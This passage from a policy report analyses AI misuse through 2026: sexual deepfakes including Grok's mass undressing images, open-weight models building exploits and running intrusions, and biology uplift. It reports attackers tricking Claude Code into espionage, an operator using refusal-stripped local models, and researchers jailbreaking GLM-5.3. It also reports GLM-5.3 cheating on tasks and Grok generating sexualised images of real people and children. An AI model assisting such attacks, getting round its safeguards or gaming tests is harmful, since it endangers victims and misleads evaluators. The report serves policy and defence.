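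Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that targets have shifted towards ordinary people. The comparison exaggerates the shift, because the best-studied earlier marketplace, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrities as targets. The program that separated celebrities from other people was also only 88% accurate in a test on 100 images. Some shift is still plausible, since almost everyone has one clear photograph online but most private people do not have dozens.

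### The Grok episode

The largest documented case involved a hosted service. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. By comparison, MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

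The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 11 days as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few such images, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. The group's definition of sexualised was broad and included people in swimwear or underwear. Some of the adults may also have been fictional or have requested the edits themselves. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) similarly found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images in a separate sample.

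xAI could intervene because the model ran on its servers. X restricted image generation to paying users on about 8 January and announced on 14 January that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

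The table shows where the models ran in each case.

| Case | Training for each new victim | Where the model ran | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude, 2019 | None | The user's computer | The developer, until people had copies |
| Models imitating one person, from 2022 | Yes, unless someone had shared a suitable model | Mostly users' own computers | Sites that share models |
| Open models on 4chan, 2026 | None with newer models | Mostly producers' own or rented computers | Sites that share models; the forum |
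| Commercial "nudification" sites | None | The site's servers | The operator, web hosts, payment companies |
| Grok, 2025–26 | None | xAI's servers | xAI and X |

The hosted service produced far more images than the forum, but its owner could cut the number within days, which nobody can do for open models. Civitai banned models of real people after the Oxford study, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 5,000 of them moved to Hugging Face. Cui and colleagues looked at the explicit models that forum users shared through one archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of these models at least once, but all were still available to download.

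### Child abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The half-yearly rate therefore nearly tripled. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. Videos have increased even faster, from 13 realistic AI videos in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

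These figures count what analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. They are not comparable with the far higher estimate of 23,000 images of children from Grok alone, because the IWF applies the legal definition of abuse material and the Grok estimate includes children in swimwear. The IWF's totals do not separate material made with hosted models from material made with local ones, so they cannot show how much of it a provider could have blocked.

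### Sextortion and abusive messages

In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of a victim unless they pay or send more images. Under-18s in the UK can report such images through a service called Report Remove. It received more sextortion reports in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and 95% involved boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

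It is unclear how much sextortion involves AI. Puri links the "global sextortion crisis" that the FBI declared in 2023 to generative models, but a criminal can trick a teenager into sending a real picture without using an image model. AI helps most when the victim has sent nothing, because the criminal can fake a picture from a social media photograph. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, from children who believed someone had faked an image of them. Some of those fakes may come from ordinary editing software, and not every report involves blackmail.

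There is even less data on harassment by text. Any model that can write a fraudulent email can write a threat, but a harasser can write one unaided, so AI adds almost nothing to a single message. It can add more by producing messages in bulk or by impersonating the victim. In early 2025 a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty to a long stalking campaign in which he had used hosted chatbots to impersonate his victim, a professor, and invite strangers to her home.

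### Why a training threshold could not have prevented this

Stable Diffusion's developers reported using 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 to train the first version. At the chip's theoretical top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, this gives:

- 150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The real total was lower, because chips never run at full speed throughout training. Even this upper limit is about 60 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 600 times below the American ones. Later models are larger, but the biggest version of Wan 2.1 has only 14 billion parameters. By the usual formula, which is rougher for video, its developers would have had to train it on about 120 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly eight times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

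A training-compute threshold low enough to cover Stable Diffusion would also have covered a great many harmless research and commercial models, and one low enough to cover DeepNude would have meant regulating home computers. Any such rule would also have had to apply before 2022, since people have kept copies of the early models.

Grok is a partial exception because xAI trains models above the thresholds, but sexual images fall outside the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Undressing people in photographs also did not require a frontier model, so if a rule had stopped xAI from training its largest language model, the company could still have offered an image editor built on a much smaller model.

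### Rules on use and distribution

The European Union's ban on AI systems for making sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, adding two prohibitions to the AI Act. Under the first, companies may not sell, put into service or use a system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The second covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. General-purpose image tools remain legal if they have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

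The EU's ban on AI nudification does not depend on training compute, so it applies to a tiny model as much as to Grok, but enforcement is harder. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU when the ban began. The ban probably does little about private use on a home computer, because the AI Act generally exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes.

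The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, or to threaten to do so, which covers much sextortion. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. These rules apply whether the image came from Grok or from a model running on a laptop. But the Act does not prohibit making an image and keeping it, and victims can only request removal if they know the image exists. Cui and colleagues point out that fakes of private people rarely leave the thread where they first appear, so the victims may never find out.

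Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 American state laws. Several punish whoever "creates" a fake without making clear whether that means the user, the app's operator or the model's developer.

Other rules make platforms look for the images. In September, Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or should first enforce the ones it has.

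British criminal law goes furthest in covering local use. Adapting or distributing a model designed to generate child abuse material is now an offence, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), so police can act against the person who fine-tunes the model as well as the one who shares the pictures. A separate offence covers creating an intimate fake of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it. These laws may deter people, and they allow a prosecution once police have seized a computer. They cannot stop someone from running a model at home, and the police are unlikely to hear of it unless that person shares the image or boasts about it.

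## Malware and cyberattacks

Hacking ability was still improving quickly with each new language model in 2026, whereas image models had been good enough for sexual deepfakes for years. Some kinds of cyber misuse have long needed only a running model, and others became possible that way during 2026. No open-weight model has publicly achieved the most difficult attacks.

AI models can write malware (malicious software) and the other programs an attacker needs. They can search a victim's software for flaws and turn a flaw into an exploit, a working method of attack. They can also run an intrusion, from the first foothold in a network to the theft of data.

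| Work the AI does | Class in December 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and correcting code | Inference-only | How much it adds to the tools criminals already had |
| Finding unknown flaws | Inference-only for much widely used software | How much open models miss in the best-protected programs |
| Turning a published fix into an exploit | Inference-only for Firefox, as tested that autumn | Whether open models can do the same to Chrome or Windows |
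| Running a whole intrusion | Inference-only against small, weakly defended networks | Whether any accessible model can get past active defenders |

### Help with code

Criminals can get programming help from almost any current model. Soon after Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some had paid other criminals for malicious chatbots or stolen access to hosted models. They could now download GLM-5.2 and run it themselves without a provider noticing.

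The uplift at this level may still be modest. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found in real attacks was not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so faster coding alone would change little. Saxe expects a bigger effect from privately run agents that help with many tasks at once under a criminal's supervision.

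### Finding flaws

The best public evidence on finding flaws comes from Firefox, because its maker, Mozilla, has worked closely with Anthropic. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, a number that Anthropic says equals almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Anthropic's next major model for this work, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 in its initial evaluation, according to Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla attributes the change partly to more capable models and partly to better methods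 for directing them and filtering out false reports.

Open-weight models can do this work too. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, in software that includes the core of the Linux operating system. Its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reported both results in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, using Z.ai's own numbers.

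An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit for it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

### Turning published fixes into exploits

When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it for clues to the flaw it repairs, then target people who haven't installed it. Security researchers call the time between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap. For a long time, building an exploit from a fix was slow, specialised work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or longer to exploit.

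In June, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving six Claude models, with safeguards turned off, 18 recent fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none.

They also tested models on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, a harder task because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model built any. All eight were ready within hours, whereas Microsoft's automatic update service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices.

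In June, then, anyone without access to Mythos Preview still needed frontier training to attack Windows this way. By October, open-weight models had part of this ability. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox and the information public on its release day. They told the model to look for security fixes that had not yet reached users, and left it to work alone. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements when it publishes them, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), so the model also had to recognise which changes were security fixes.

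GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Each cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. At the chip prices used above for fine-tuning, $1,000 buys at most about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of the EU's threshold for training compute.

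The $1,000 does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment, so an attacker's first exploit might cost much more than later ones. The six successes are also not independent. The attacks on the most recent versions all used the same second flaw, which was not public and which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

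GLM-5.3's six out of six and Mythos Preview's eight of 18 Firefox fixes come from different tests, so they do not show that GLM-5.3 is better. Xiao and colleagues assigned Mythos Preview one fix at a time and counted how many it could exploit. Epoch AI let GLM-5.3 choose among all the fixes waiting for release, and it needed only one route into each version, which is closer to an attacker's situation. But Epoch AI's target was harder because it was the complete browser, while Anthropic tested one component separately.

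### Running a whole intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks to see how far a model can get by itself. One has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per run. Even a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would need about 8 × 10^19 FLOP for a run of that length, less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU's training-compute threshold.

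AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives results for two open-weight models on this network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

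Later that month, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same network. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven.

One success in ten is enough for a criminal who can try again or choose another victim. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it initial access. But the simulated network has no defenders or defensive software, a model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that the attack could be completed. A real security team could cut off an intruder who makes a mistake, so the results are much weaker evidence about attacks on banks, power companies or government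 networks with good defences.

### How far open models trail in hacking

AISI also used 70 shorter tasks, ranging from exercises for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge to problems for people with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The table shows the lags between the most closely matched open and closed models, along with estimates from other testers.

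| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI's 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI's set of cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research's 291 tasks | Open models in general | Closed models in general | 5.7 months |
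| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its range of 4 to 7 months suggests that the gap is narrowing. AISI treats the longer lag on the simulated network as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model with the necessary hacking skills might also stall there because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

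Barry published the Epoch AI figure in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It is at the longer end of AISI's range. The Decoder reports the Lyptus Research estimate, and CAISI's estimate comes from its assessment of GLM-5.2. The groups used different tests and open models, so the differences between their estimates are weak evidence of whether the lag changed between July and October.

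Open models improved greatly over the summer. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai kept the same base model and achieved the gains through further training, which included practice on hacking tasks.

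In OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, fine-tuning barely improved hacking ability, but GLM-5.2 evidently had more room to improve. Few criminals could repeat what Z.ai did, but a well-funded government might. A regulator who watched only for large pretraining runs would miss some important increases in hacking ability. The European and American thresholds count a developer's further training, but they exempt any model whose total training compute stays below them.

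GLM-5.3 remains behind the best closed models at building exploits. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on Chrome's code engine, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a broader test called ExploitGym, it solved 105 of 869 tasks within a two-hour limit, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Such scores do not always show that a model can exploit the intended flaw. In research that noze cites, models often reached the goal through a different flaw, and the share of successes that used the intended one ranged from 36% to 83%. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete some multi-stage attacks but cheated on some tasks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

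### Attacks on real targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known account of an intrusion carried out mostly by an AI model. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and tricked the model into helping. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

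The hackers did not train a model, so this was inference-only misuse. Because Anthropic hosted the model they used, it could detect the campaign and shut it down. A similar group would no longer need Anthropic, since anyone can download GLM-5.2. By AISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which were both released after the campaign.

Hackers used AI agents to attack Taiwanese government agencies in July 2026. Over four days, the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack (*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, 2026). The targets included the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency (Ynetnews, *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation*, 2026). Experts suspected Chinese hackers, but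 neither Dream nor the Taiwanese government confirmed this.

Press reports called an AI-driven hacking campaign against Taiwan the first fully autonomous attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry was more cautious, describing a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents such as OpenClaw and saying that the agencies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a separate AI model carry out tasks on a computer, so its use doesn't show whether the hackers ran open weights or paid for a hosted model. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* mentions eight AI models. Which models they were matters for policy because a provider could have cut off only the hosted ones.

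A case from November 2026 is much clearer on this point, though the account comes from a company that sells security software. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. The operator broke into universities and emergency services providers and stole medical and personal data.

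Commercial models helped the operator build the system but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or attack anyone. Some Chinese open models also refused, so the operator switched to local models modified to remove refusals. These models were less effective, were further limited by the available hardware, and made many mistakes. They also skipped some potentially valuable targets, which they treated as outside their instructions.

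In this case, refusals reduced the harm by making the attacks less effective, but they didn't prevent the breaches because the operator could still run a weaker model at home. How much protection refusals give in future depends on how capable models without them become.

### Restricting, delaying and filtering

Developers have tried to limit cyber misuse at different points in a model's life. Anthropic did so with a finished model, Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from commercial release and began Project Glasswing, a programme to give selected defenders access (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

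Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also concluded in September that the head start was over. They consider GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, strong at building complete exploits, and they got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against protected versions of Claude. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers think open ones are dangerous, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment triggered no refusals from any provider, although the researchers described the task as a security exercise.

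The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of a little under five months. Mozilla used that time as well as anyone, but GLM-5.3 still found ways into Firefox in September and October. Defenders can remove many flaws in that time and still not make a large program safe.

Z.ai chose a much shorter delay of two weeks. It announced GLM-5.3 in August and gave selected security partners access, but held back the weights while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards included screening for risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks.

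Two weeks is a short time to repair software. In the Firefox sample that Xiao and colleagues studied, half of the fixes took at least 19 days from publication to release, so some flaws that a partner found on the first day would still have been open when the weights came out. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters. In *a year to fix security*, jyn estimates that a computer that can run this version costs $5,000 to $15,000.

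Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Even so, Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at work like their Firefox experiment.

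A likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A developer can remove descriptions of attacks, but a model that can repair complicated software can often work out how to break it. Biology may be easier to filter, since a model can be useful for most purposes without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Z.ai argues that open models make everyone safer. It says attackers will get capable tools anyway, so the maintainers of small open-source projects should have them too, not only the companies that Anthropic selects. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 together with OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws. Open models can also help after an attack. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in it had suffered.

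The argument that AI models help defenders is strongest for finding software flaws. Developers usually know their code better than an attacker does, and they can search it before release. A single fix protects everyone who installs it. Open weights also let an organisation analyse sensitive code without sending it to another company. If defenders everywhere used these models thoroughly, attackers would find fewer flaws to exploit.

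Users install fixes some time after developers publish them, and experiments by Anthropic and Epoch AI show how dangerous this delay has become. Each published fix gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs, so finding flaws faster can increase the risk for people who update slowly. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. The researchers do not say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

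Browsers are among the easiest programs to protect this way because they update themselves. Xiao and colleagues point out that factory control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance schedules, and that some run software only the manufacturer can change. Their owners could use GLM-5.3 to find a flaw but be unable to fix it for months, while an attacker could use the same model to exploit it within days.

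## Biological and chemical weapons

A hacker can do everything on a computer, but someone making a biological or chemical weapon has to obtain materials, work with them in a laboratory and release the result. AI helps mainly by providing information for these steps. How these weapons fit into the three classes depends on how much that information helps the person and which models can supply it.

General language models can explain published research, help plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design models are trained on DNA or protein sequences and can predict how a sequence will behave or propose new ones. A language model might help more people make an existing weapon, whereas a design model is more useful to someone who already has the skills and wants to make a new one.

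### From test questions to the laboratory

The best-known early study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk. Small teams at the research institute RAND played attackers and wrote plans. There were 15 teams of three, according to Walsh (2024). Some had only the internet and others also had one of two language models, with up to 80 hours per team, and judges rated the plans on a nine-point scale, according to AI CERTs. With about five teams in each condition, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and Walsh warned against treating the result as conclusive. The models tested are also long out of date.

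Since then, language models have overtaken experts on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which include images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship a score of about 61%, excluding questions the model refused to answer, compared with 21.6% for experts.

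Novices also do much better on such questions with AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), their accuracy across several tests rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with language models. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds; the share of correct answers rose about 3.4-fold.

A correct answer from a model does not guarantee a successful experiment. The largest trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that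 together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, included o3, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| VCT questions answered correctly | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Questions on human pathogens answered correctly | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Laboratory: kept cells growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |
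| Laboratory: finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The first two rows come from the study of written questions and the last two from the laboratory trial, which had different participants. In the trial, four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks. The difference between the two groups in growing cells was just short of statistical significance.

The trial does not rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards, and the range includes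 no effect. The range makes a fivefold improvement from mid-2025 models very unlikely, but it is compatible with a doubling.

Models that outscored virologists on tests gave novices little help. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests overstate how useful the models are to novices. Experts write the questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

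The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, which raises the success rate after that first step from 21% to 41%.

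The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have raised everyone to their success rate. Still, the software caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

### Why developers tightened their safeguards

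Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before this trial began. The company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make a weapon, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 by treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology. Both companies began to run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous biology.

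Anthropic now uses two thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, covers known weapons. MCNAIR, in an outside review of Anthropic's assessments, describes it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and use such weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons and depends on whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

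Anthropic treats its recent top models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June 2026 it wrote that this judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so these judgements may not all use the same standard.

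The latest system card, for Mythos 5.2, released in November, describes an exercise in which teams using the model had 16 hours to write research reports on harmless stand-ins for weapons work (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not reach the CB-2 threshold, but complains that Anthropic does not say what result would have reached it. MCNAIR asks for larger human trials and for outsiders to run some of the tests.

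Like RAND's, these exercises measure planning, but they now show a clear effect. *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports a virology planning trial with trained biologists. The average score was 0.27 out of 1 without AI and 0.68 with the model working as an agent. Plans written with the model's help still averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Opus 4.6.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show that a provider can restrict the use of such abilities. The model refused consistently when OpenAI's classifiers were on. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in one hazardous test, whereas earlier models had refused them all. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request.

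Safeguards also hinder ordinary research. In August Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, but it continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Biomedical organisations that need more access can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

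### What open-weight models can do

None of these protections applies to a model that people download and run themselves. Whether this kind of help already needs only a running model therefore depends on how capable open-weight models are in biology, and there is much less public evidence about that than about their hacking ability.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares how often 52 models from ten developers refuse dangerous biology questions. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate. An open-weight model's refusals matter little anyway, since people can remove them cheaply.

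The ability of open-weight models to help is harder to establish. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that even a version of gpt-oss tuned for biology was slightly weaker overall than o3. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by two to ten months on general measures, and Claude Opus 4 and o3 are more than 18 months old. The best open models can therefore probably give as much help now as those two.

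The same lag suggests that they may be considerably better. In April 2026 SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on its written biology tests, and an open-weight equivalent would be due by about the end of the year. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already matched Fable 5.1 on one general index, and Fable 5.1 is newer than Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic in June. That score could be a poor guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability in biology, because its developer may have trained it less on the subject or removed dangerous material. An independent biology test of the model with its refusals removed would be far better evidence.

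The level of help that AI models gave in mid-2025, which prompted the stricter safeguards, almost certainly needs only a running model by now. That help was modest in the laboratory trial. The help that Anthropic described in June 2026 may also need only a running model, but nobody has measured how much difference it makes in laboratory work.

### Models that design proteins and genomes

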